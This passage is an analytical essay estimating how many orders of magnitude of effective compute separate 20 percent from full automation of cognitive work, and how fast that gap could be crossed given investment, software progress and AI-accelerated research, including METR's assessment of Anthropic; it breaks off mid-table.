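Data on human brain size suggest a much smaller gap, about 2 OOMs. Studies find a modest correlation between brain volume and IQ, from which Davidson estimates that a brain 10 percent larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase amounts to 24 successive increases of 10 percent, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He takes this as roughly the difference between someone who could do less than a fifth of cognitive work and someone who could do nearly all of it. A model ten times as large usually needs ten times as much training data, and therefore a hundred times as much compute, or 2 OOMs.

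The *Takeoff speeds report* adds two comparisons with animals:

- A human brain does about three times as much computation as a chimpanzee's and may use it three times as efficiently. If that difference is enough to cross the gap, the gap is only 1 to 2 OOMs.
- Rat brains are about a hundred times smaller than human brains. If rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of cognitive work, the gap is 4 to 6 OOMs. Davidson finds this less plausible than the comparison with chimpanzees.

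The main weakness is that AI's abilities are much less even than a person's. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. An AI that is poor at most things may still automate a fifth of the economy by being excellent at some of them, which brings the 20 percent milestone forward and widens the gap. The reviewer also knew of no evidence that larger-brained people learn from more experience, so a tenfold larger brain might correspond to only ten times the training compute, not a hundred. That correction would narrow the gap, but by far less than the unevenness of AI widens it.

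Language models now provide a more direct test. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with a known spread of human scores, and estimates that each OOM of effective compute adds about one human standard deviation of ability. Davidson's figures for brains imply almost four per OOM, since an IQ standard deviation is 15 points. At Redwood Research's rate, going from IQ 45 to 155 would take about 7 OOMs instead of 2.

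A rough measurement of AI is better evidence here than a correlation among human brains extrapolated to ten times the normal brain size, even though Redwood Research calls its method messy and exams are an imperfect guide to work. The brain comparisons deserve much less weight than they had in 2023.

### Automating part of a job

The gap may be smaller than these comparisons suggest if companies find it hard to automate only part of a job. Suppose an AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Someone has to prepare the plan, check the result and fit both into the rest of the work. The company may save nothing until the AI can do nearly the whole job.

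The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with 100 basic tasks. Each job consists of 90 of these tasks, and companies can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of them. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, companies can't use it in most jobs until it has learned almost 90 of the 100. Partial automation then begins in nearly every job at about the same time, shortly before full automation.

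Davidson gives this argument a good deal of weight but doesn't quantify it. The argument depends on the one-year limit in his definition of "readily". If companies had ten years to adapt, they could rebuild jobs around much weaker AI, and the gap in compute would be wider.

AI research now looks quite unlike the example. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, although it does none of it autonomously. So partial automation is clearly possible well before AI can do everything, at least for software companies that know how to use it. A hospital or a tax office may find it much harder. The argument is still a reason to expect a smaller gap for the whole economy, but probably not one that is several orders of magnitude smaller.

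### Training on long tasks

Some work takes months to show whether it has succeeded. Cotra's biological anchors report accounts for this delay with the "horizon length", roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to run a company might get it only after a year.

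If AI could automate easy tasks with one-second feedback but needed one-year feedback for the hardest, a model of the same size would need about 30 million times as much training compute for the hardest tasks, because a year contains about 30 million seconds. That is a gap of 7.5 OOMs. Davidson considers ten seconds and one month more realistic, which gives a little over 5 OOMs. He puts little weight on the result because he isn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept.

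Recent AI gives more reason to doubt that compute must rise in proportion to the length of the task. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index take a professional a day or more, and AI completes a good share of the index even though its training begins with next-word prediction. Skills learned from quick feedback evidently carry over to longer work. It is less clear whether they carry over to work that lasts months, where mistakes have more time to accumulate and there are fewer examples to learn from.

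### How Davidson arrives at 4

The *Takeoff speeds report* rates the importance of each line of evidence from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Davidson's estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation | Sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Differences between domains | About 5 OOMs, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within a domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
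| Animal brains | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Human brains | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller gap | 4 |
| Training on long tasks | Over 5 OOMs | 2 |

Davidson doesn't give a formula for combining them. A weighted average of the five rows with numerical estimates comes to about 4.2 OOMs, counting long tasks as 5 and human brains as 2.5. The difficulty of partly automating jobs would bring this down slightly, to about the 4 he chose.

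The reviewer thinks averaging is a mistake because several of these figures are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, the estimate should be at least 5, not the average of 3.5. Some of the differences may also add up. If the hardest language task needs 4 OOMs more than the easiest, and reinforcement learning needs another 4, the full range is 8 OOMs.

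This criticism is sound where the figures are lower bounds, and it favours a gap above 4. But the bounds are loose guesses, and taking the highest of several guesses tends to select the one with the largest error. Estimates above 8 are also rare. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, gives about 10 OOMs as the largest plausible gap anyone had suggested. That gap starts when AI first noticeably affects the economy, which is probably before the 20 percent milestone.

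Davidson's simulations, by contrast, favor a narrower gap, with a median of 3.3 OOMs. He discards input combinations that imply the AI of the time could already have automated more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. Wide gaps are more likely to fail this test because they place the easiest tasks within reach of existing AI. The test made sense in 2023, but a forecaster running the model now would need one that fits what AI can do in 2026. That would allow wider gaps, unless the forecaster also lowered the requirement for full automation.

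### Where tasks fall between 20 and 100 percent

The gap fixes only two points on the scale. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says that he interpolates between them to find the compute needed for every share in between. With his best guesses, the model's code places the tasks as follows:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective FLOP for training |
|---|---|
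| 5% | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

Each OOM of effective compute automates about 18 percent of all cognitive tasks between 20 and 50 percent automation, and about 22 percent between 50 and 100 percent. The curve is therefore close to a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. The evidence about brains and benchmarks doesn't support this shape in particular, because it concerns only the total compute gap between 20 and 100 percent automation.

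How automation rises across the gap matters because AI that does more of the research also speeds up the remaining progress. According to Davidson, automating half of research tasks at least doubles research output, because people can concentrate on the other half. Automating three quarters at least quadruples it. Suppose two forecasters agree on a gap of 4 OOMs, but one thinks AI will reach 75 percent automation after the first OOM and the other thinks it will take three. The first expects at least four times the normal research output for the last three OOMs, while the second expects it only for the last one, so their estimates of the time from partial to full automation could differ by years.

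The curve for research may also differ from the curve for the economy. The reviewer expects much of AI research to be easy to automate compared with other work. Computers can check whether code runs, benchmarks show whether a model has improved, and little of the work is physical. These are good reasons to expect research to be ahead of the economy at first, but they apply less to choosing which question to study, so the last parts of research may still be much harder to automate.

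Because of how the model interpolates, widening the gap lowers the compute requirements for milestones below 20 percent. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but leaves the 20 percent milestone at 10^32. The gap grows from 4 to 7 OOMs, and the code stretches the lower part of the curve by the same proportion, so the requirement for 5 percent falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. There is no obvious reason why the simplest office work should take twelve times less compute to automate because the best scientists' work takes more. The lower requirements also bring forward the "wake-up" in investment, which the model sets at 6 percent.

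### A distribution of tasks that may have no end

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024) describe the same landscape more formally in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to do each task. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity at any given time, and that level rises exponentially. The share of work that AI can do depends on how tasks are distributed by complexity.

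If the distribution has an upper limit, AI eventually passes it and full automation arrives on a definite date. Korinek and Suh think the human brain's finite capacity for computation gives some reason to expect a limit. If the distribution has no limit, AI keeps automating more tasks but never finishes. Their main example of this case is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of increasingly rare and difficult tasks.

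Suppose each OOM automates half of the remaining tasks. Starting from 20 percent, AI would reach 60 percent after one OOM, 80 after two, 90 after three and 95 after four. Davidson's 4 OOMs would then automate most of the work, but no number of OOMs would automate all of it. His model excludes this possibility by assuming that full automation requires a finite amount of effective compute. A forecaster who takes the Pareto case seriously has to choose an end point below 100 percent, such as 95 percent, for the interval to be finite.

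Korinek and Suh choose bounded distributions that produce full automation in 5 or 20 years, a range suggested by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so they don't provide an independent estimate of the gap. They also use compute to mean the amount needed to run AI on a task, while Davidson uses it to mean the amount needed to train the AI. The two may be correlated, since harder tasks often need larger models, but they aren't interchangeable.

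Describing work as a set of mental operations is one way to account for new tasks. Writing instructions for AI, for example, is a new job that consists of existing operations: deciding what one wants, writing, and reading and judging the result. If other new jobs also consist of existing operations, AI that could do all of those operations could do jobs that don't exist yet. This is reasonable in principle, but the hard part of a job may be combining many operations reliably, which a list of separate operations leaves out.

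Defining full automation as "all human work", including physical tasks, would widen the gap further. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that perception and movement can take several OOMs more compute to run than reasoning, so people might keep some physical tasks for a very long time. Davidson's narrower gap avoids most of this difficulty because his end point covers only cognitive tasks.

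### GATE's gap fraction

The other main estimate comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model that simulates investment in AI, the automation it makes possible and the resulting growth. GATE sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of the simulation and full automation:

gap fraction = (C(100%) − C(20%)) / (C(100%) − C(initial))

C is the base-10 logarithm of the effective compute required, so differences in C are in orders of magnitude (OOMs). A fraction of zero means AI automates nothing further until it can automate everything, and a fraction of one means automation starts rising immediately.

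The simulation begins in 2025 with a largest run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and puts full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 OOMs higher. Multiplying that distance by the default fraction of 0.52 gives a gap of 5.6 OOMs (or 5.7 with the distance rounded to 11). The paper's table of inputs instead lists the default as 0.55, which gives 5.9. The paper's recommended range of 0.4 to 0.8 gives gaps of 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs.

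GATE's default gap is larger than Davidson's 4 OOMs partly because the two define the gap differently. GATE assumes that computers could already do 10 percent of tasks in 2025, counting the effects of decades of ordinary computing. Its gap starts at that level, and the share then rises in a straight line to 100 percent, reaching 20 percent after a ninth of the gap. Measured from 20 percent, where Davidson's gap starts, GATE's default gap is 5.0 OOMs, only one more than Davidson's.

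The two ends of GATE's distance also appear to use different units. The requirement comes from Cotra's work, which used 2020 algorithms as its baseline, whereas GATE measures algorithmic efficiency relative to 2025. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, the true distance is about 2.4 OOMs shorter, and the default gap falls from 5.6 to 4.4.

Epoch AI describes its evidence for the fraction as weak, and the default depends on a guess that substantial automation will begin within about a decade, after 5 more OOMs of training compute. That leaves about 6 of the 10.8 OOMs. Because the gap already depends on an expected date for early automation, it is awkward to use for extending a forecast of an early milestone. If substantial automation began in 2026 instead, after about 2 OOMs, the fraction would be about 0.8 and the gap almost 9 OOMs, or a little over 6 after correcting the units.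 As with Davidson's figures, a forecaster can avoid such a wide gap by lowering the requirement for full automation.

GATE adds little support for a gap near 4 or 5 OOMs. It takes the concept of the gap from Davidson, cites him as one of its reasons for expecting substantial automation within a decade, and relies on the same biological anchors for the upper end, so an error in those anchors would make both estimates wrong.

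### Sudden jumps, data and training environments

All of these estimates assume that AI improves continuously, with each increase in effective compute letting it do a few more tasks. If a single discovery could take AI from automating 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent, the interval might be very short even if the gap were wide. The reviewer thought this could easily happen, because chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a language model to reason step by step, had produced abilities that didn't look like the result of a slightly larger training run. The reviewer thought another technique of that kind might be enough to reach full automation within a few years.

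Davidson finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing. He gives about a 6 percent chance to a large discontinuity around the human level, meaning a single step equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

So far his view has held up better. Step-by-step reasoning was a major advance and became a standard part of AI, but people still do most cognitive work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly, but over several releases, and the "rising tide" that Mertens and colleagues found also fits his view. None of this rules out a later jump, particularly once AI does much of the research itself, but 6 percent doesn't look unreasonably low.

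Effective compute could also mislead without any jump, because algorithms don't all improve AI in the same way. The reviewer points out that transformers, the design behind modern language models, have a bigger advantage over an older design in larger training runs. By the reviewer's figures, 4 OOMs of compute for a transformer are equivalent to about 4.7 OOMs for the older design. A better design may therefore cross part of the gap just by being used at a larger scale.

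Other improvements may not help cross the gap at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do and the share of tasks it can do. For example, an advance that halves the compute needed to write routine code doesn't enable AI to manage a project. Counting every efficiency gain as progress across the gap would therefore make full automation seem closer than it is.

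Data is a more serious omission. Two tasks may need the same amount of compute, yet AI may learn one years earlier because it comes with millions of worked examples or a test that checks every answer. For the other, developers may have to build a training environment, a simulated setting in which AI can practise and receive feedback. Davidson suggests that a fuller model would measure a combined gap in compute and data. He expects some of the forces that raise effective compute to increase the supply of data too, since rising investment pays for data and AI can help produce it. But compute and algorithmic efficiency were already doubling every one to three years, while high-quality data wasn't, so data could take longer to accumulate.

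This could shorten or lengthen the interval. Good environments for office work might let AI learn many tasks at once, with little extra compute. For work where success is hard to judge or takes years to appear, such as setting a company's strategy, more compute may achieve little until someone finds a way to provide feedback. Davidson's personal estimates allow for some delay from gathering data, but his 4 OOMs do not include it.

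## Turning the gap into years

A gap of 4 OOMs could take one year or fifteen to cross, depending on how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows. Davidson first estimates how fast it would grow if people kept investing in AI but used it only for demonstrations. He then assumes AI does some of the research, which makes the crossing much faster.

### Human investment alone

Developers can increase the effective compute of a training run by spending more on it, by using chips that do more operations per dollar, or by improving their software, which here means algorithms and other training methods. These factors multiply:

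effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of three factors, so its yearly growth in OOMs is the sum of their yearly growth in OOMs. A factor that doubles every three years adds 0.1 OOMs a year.

Davidson expects the money spent on AI chips worldwide to double every three years after the "wake-up" in investment. He bases this on chipmakers' revenue, how long it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. For a while, a developer can scale up a single run faster than the world total grows by using a larger fraction of the world's chips for it. He expects that fraction to triple every year until it reaches a cap. In 2023 it had room to grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, but he thought only 1 to 2 OOMs would remain by 2030.

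He estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research brings about five doublings in operations per dollar. But cumulative spending responds slowly to larger budgets. If growth in yearly budgets jumps from 5 to 17 percent a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10 percent a year. Operations per dollar therefore double every three years at first, and faster later.

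Software gains less from research spending, with each doubling of the cumulative total bringing only 1.25 doublings in efficiency. Davidson expects software efficiency to double every 2.2 years, which is a deliberately cautious estimate. In most areas where researchers had measured progress, algorithms were doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he assumed that the methods needed for full automation were improving more slowly.

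Leaving aside the growing fraction of chips, these rates add up to about 0.34 OOMs a year: 0.10 from spending, 0.10 from chips and 0.14 from software. Faster progress in chips later brings the total to roughly 0.4. Developers can cover one of the 4 OOMs by using a larger fraction of the world's chips, and the other three take about eight years at 0.4 a year. Averaged over the whole gap:

4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOMs a year = 8 years

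A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two to three years, because the larger fraction of chips covers half of it.

When Davidson ran the Full Takeoff Model assuming no help from AI, the interval was about 12 years instead of eight. The model includes complications that the simple sum leaves out. For example, manufacturers may have to upgrade a factory before producing a new chip, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

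### The same sum with current growth rates

Effective compute has been growing much faster than 0.5 OOMs a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, shows training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs. Most of that growth comes from spending on training, which has grown 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOMs). The rest comes from chips, whose performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year (0.17 OOMs). Spending is growing about as fast as Davidson expected just after the wake-up, when developers are still moving more of the world's chips into single runs.

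Software progress is harder to measure. Researchers usually compare the training compute of models with similar ability that came out at different times. Few models are suitable, and companies often keep the compute secret. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI gives an example of how misleading these comparisons can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of more than 200 million times (5^12).

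More careful estimates differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. The figure comes from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a yearly gain of 6.3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, gives 9 times for the best algorithms, with estimates from 3 to 40. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

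Here is the simple sum for 4 OOMs with each of these figures, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year:

| Yearly software progress | Growth in effective compute | Time to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.2 OOMs a year | 3.4 years |
| 6.3 times (Eli Lifland) | 1.5 OOMs a year | 2.7 years |
| 9 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.7 OOMs a year | 2.4 years |
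| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1.7 OOMs a year | 2.4 years |

Even with software progress of 2 times a year, the bottom of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), crossing the gap would take four years, half of what Davidson got from the same calculation. At current rates, developers would cross his gap without further help from AI in about the same time as it takes in his simulations, where AI does help.

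There are two reasons not to simply replace his eight years with three. Most of the software figures come from benchmarks, and developers may be improving AI fastest on the tasks that benchmarks measure. If so, some of the growth in effective compute doesn't bring AI closer to doing the hardest tasks. The gap may also be wider than 4 OOMs. If AI is passing the 20 percent milestone now and full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP, about 6 OOMs remain. Closing that gap would take 5.1 years if software improves threefold a year, or 3.5 years if it improves tenfold a year.

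### How long current growth can last

If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will be about 70 times as high after 3.4 years. Developers can pay for some of that growth with rising revenue and investment, but they also need enough chips.

The cap on the fraction of the world's chips matters here because training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs. Epoch AI expects leading companies to hold a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, after which their computing power can grow only about as fast as total production. With training compute growing at 0.4 OOMs a year, closing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 4.5 years if software improves threefold a year, or 2.9 years if it improves tenfold. Faster chip production could prevent the slowdown,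 but yearly capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion.

Developers have also been lengthening their training runs, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI, but they can't do so indefinitely. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

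Slower growth in compute might slow software progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most measured gains in efficiency depend on the size of the training run. In the paper's experiments, for example, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as runs get larger, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. The simple sum treats growth in software and growth in compute as independent, so it would overestimate progress when compute growth slows.

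It isn't clear how strong this effect is at the scale of current AI. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results for leading models are extrapolations over another five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain much of the progress. The Epoch AI essay points out that AI improved a good deal during a year in which training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by a dependence on scale.

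### How partial automation speeds up research

Automating half of a research team's tasks lets the researchers spend all their time on the other half, so the team's output doubles if AI does just enough to match their pace. In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x).

A company can usually run many more copies of an AI than it has researchers, so AI can do far more than keep up. This helps, but only to a point. If people have time to choose and interpret ten experiments a week, there is little benefit in AI preparing a thousand. Economists describe such situations with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which combines several inputs and has a parameter, ρ, for how well more of one can make up for too little of another. With unlimited AI labour, output in Davidson's version rises to at most

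1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3:

| Tasks automated | Minimum, 1/(1 − x) | Maximum, 1/(1 − x)^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Getting close to the maximum takes an enormous amount of AI labour. Suppose half the tasks are automated, and AI does 100 times as much on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs. Output is then 6.6 times the original level, and no further increase in AI labour can raise it above 8 times.

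Davidson describes the evidence for the strength of this bottleneck as only weakly relevant, yet a slightly stronger bottleneck can nearly halve the maximum gain in output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a ceiling of the same form but a slightly stronger bottleneck, with an exponent of about 2.6. Automating half of research could then raise output at most 5.9-fold, and automating three quarters could raise it at most 35-fold instead of 64-fold.

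The minimum also depends on the assumption that a company has enough computing power for AI to match people on every automated task. If AI supplies only as much labour as the human researchers do, it can at most double their output, no matter how many tasks it can perform. This limit rarely matters in Davidson's simulations.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model applies the same kind of function separately to ordinary goods and services, chip research and software research. At each step, the model finds the effective compute in the largest training run and uses it to determine which tasks AI can automate. It then calculates how much AI and people improve chips and software, and how much richer the world becomes. These results set the size of the next training run, which lets AI automate more tasks.

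Some inputs remain scarce even when AI does all the cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI without new equipment would raise world output only about sixfold and speed up chip research about 100-fold. In software research, the scarce input is computing power for experiments.

### Why progress rises less than research

AI that doubles the amount of research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose a field has accumulated 100 units of research and adds 25 in the next year, with the yearly amount growing by 25 percent a year. The accumulated total then also grows by 25 percent a year. If AI doubles the yearly amount once, from 25 to 50, the total grows by 50 percent in the first year, 42 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. The growth rate falls back towards 25 percent because each year's work is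 added to a larger total. To sustain the higher rate, AI has to multiply the yearly amount of research by a larger factor each year.

Researchers study this problem using the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If the figure stays above 1, AI that has fully automated software research could keep speeding itself up without more chips. Davidson's figure of 1.25 is just above that threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 1.07 for the efficiency of AI on tasks it can already do, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 percent of the paper's simulations. That share depends mostly on how fast efficiency is really improving. It is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

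The interval could be short even if returns are below 1. Those simulations hold chips and human researchers fixed, but in the Full Takeoff Model both keep growing as AI moves from partial to full automation. Low returns would matter more if investment stopped growing before full automation.

Another reason is that research is difficult to split up. Ten researchers rarely make progress ten times as fast as one, because some pursue the same idea and others wait for each other's results. When Davidson varied the inputs to his model one at a time, this penalty for parallel work had the third-largest effect on the length of the interval, after the training requirement and the size of the gap, and the returns to software research had the fourth-largest.

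Experiments also need computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at scale, and AI researchers that think faster would still have to wait for those tests to run. Developers with very capable AI researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but nobody has measured how large that reduction could be.

### From 12 years to five, and then to three

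With all this included, AI's help shortens the interval in Davidson's best-guess scenario from about 12 years to five. A rough calculation gives nearly the same reduction. Suppose the automated share, x, rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent across the gap, and AI speeds up all growth by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x). Each step then takes 1 − x times as long as it otherwise would. That fraction averages 0.4, so 12 years becomes 4.8. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out diminishing returns, which lengthen the interval, and any AI labour beyond the minimum, which shortens it.

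Davidson's 10,000 runs with varied inputs give the following intervals, counting only runs that reach full automation before 2100:

| Percentile | Whole economy | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |
| 99th | 28 years | 30.7 years |

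The median is well below the five years of the best-guess scenario, partly because the median gap in these runs is only 3.3 OOMs, which shortens the interval to about four years. The possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortens it by roughly another year, because research would then already be moving faster when the interval begins.

Intervals of less than a year mostly come from narrow gaps that developers can cross by using a much larger fraction of the world's chips for one training run. Heavy automation of research at the start also shortens the interval. Since runs now take months, an interval of four months would leave time for perhaps one more large run.

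The median of 2.9 years isn't very stable. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a different set of runs with a median of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045 instead of 2043. The medians differ by about eight months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs but is a reason not to treat 2.9 as precise.

Chips, like software, improve fastest near the end of the interval. In the median figures, the doubling time for operations per dollar falls from 2.7 years when full automation is five years away to 1.2 years when it is two years away and 0.3 years when it is one year away. Most of the interval therefore passes while AI's effect on research is still modest, so that early effect is particularly worth measuring.

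### METR's test of the feedback at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The data included unreleased models, but METR's staff didn't get to try them.

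Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into a single score. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Different assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

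A lasting change in the rate of progress looks more likely once the unreleased models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

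Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. They thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. One of Anthropic's researchers said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

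Another possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as for earlier models. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, six months after the start of METR's baseline period. The baseline may therefore include some unusually slow months, which would make the later acceleration look larger. But reasoning models can't easily explain a further acceleration a year after their release, unless Anthropic was late to get their full benefit.

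All three measures that sped up in the Epoch AI report lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and it gave models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. METR's result is similarly limited to tasks with clear instructions and answers. Davidson's gap also includes judging people, setting priorities and other work that is hard to grade.

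Outsiders can't check the guess of 80 percent because Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from the published assessment. A forecaster would most want this information for calculating an interval. Anthropic's own estimate offers some support for the guess. Brinsa reports that the private version of the company's August risk report put the speed-up from AI slightly below 2. Both estimates draw on Anthropic's data, so they aren't independent, but METR's staff did examine the data and reach their own conclusion.

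### What share of research the speed-up implies

If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If we assume for now that progress rises in direct proportion to research, we can use the task model to estimate the share of research that AI has automated. The minimum formula, 1/(1 − x) = 1.7, gives about 41 percent, and the maximum, 1/(1 − x)^3 = 1.7, gives about 16 percent.

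Both percentages look plausible compared with Anthropic's index, in which Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August. However, they depend heavily on the estimate of 1.9. If we use 1.4 instead and still attribute 80 percent of the increase to AI, the speed-up is 1.3 and the shares are about 24 and 9 percent.

They are also probably too low, because progress responds less than one for one to research. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, working only from the published assessment. Software is just one input to AI progress, so if total progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the supply of computing power hasn't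 sped up, researchers' work must have grown by roughly the square of the increase in software progress. Allowing for some uncertainty, she estimates 4 to 9 times as much work.

Applying her method to a speed-up of 1.7 gives slightly smaller numbers. If training compute grows fivefold a year, software has to improve about 2.2 times as fast as before if its normal rate is tenfold a year, or about 2.7 times as fast if it is threefold. Squaring these gives about 5 to 7 times as much research work. The minimum formula then implies that AI has automated 79 to 87 percent of research, and the maximum implies 41 to 49 percent.

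The lower range is easier to believe. People still supervise all the work that Claude leads at Anthropic, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. AI also works much faster than people on many tasks it can do, which puts the company closer to the maximum formula than to the minimum. So AI may have automated roughly half of the research at Anthropic, but the calculation is too uncertain to date a 20 or 50 percent milestone.

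Staff estimates of their own uplift, the factor by which AI raises their working speed, fit surprisingly well with Cotra's argument. She thinks the uplift needed by October was about 10 times, because the remaining ideas were harder to find after months of faster progress. In informal polls of Anthropic employees, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The polls are weak evidence because employees voted by emoji on Slack, and because people can easily overestimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

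Records of finished work suggest a smaller uplift, at least as a lower limit. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models and found that coding tools alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his result.

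Using one of these uplift figures as the rate of progress in an interval calculation would be a serious mistake. A gap that takes 3.4 years at normal speed would take about 3 months if progress were 12 times as fast, but almost two years at METR's 1.9. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4 means that a company gets as much from its AI as it would if its staff could do four hours of work in every hour without AI. Those staff would still have to wait for training runs to finish, so an uplift of 4 need not make progress four times as fast.

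### Feedback at current growth rates

Current growth rates and the task model can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and the automated share of research rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent across a gap of 4 OOMs. AI raises the amount of software research by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x). Software progress then rises either in proportion to research or, as in Cotra's argument about experiments, with its square root:

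| Software progress without AI's help | No feedback | Square root of research | In proportion to research |
|---|---|---|---|
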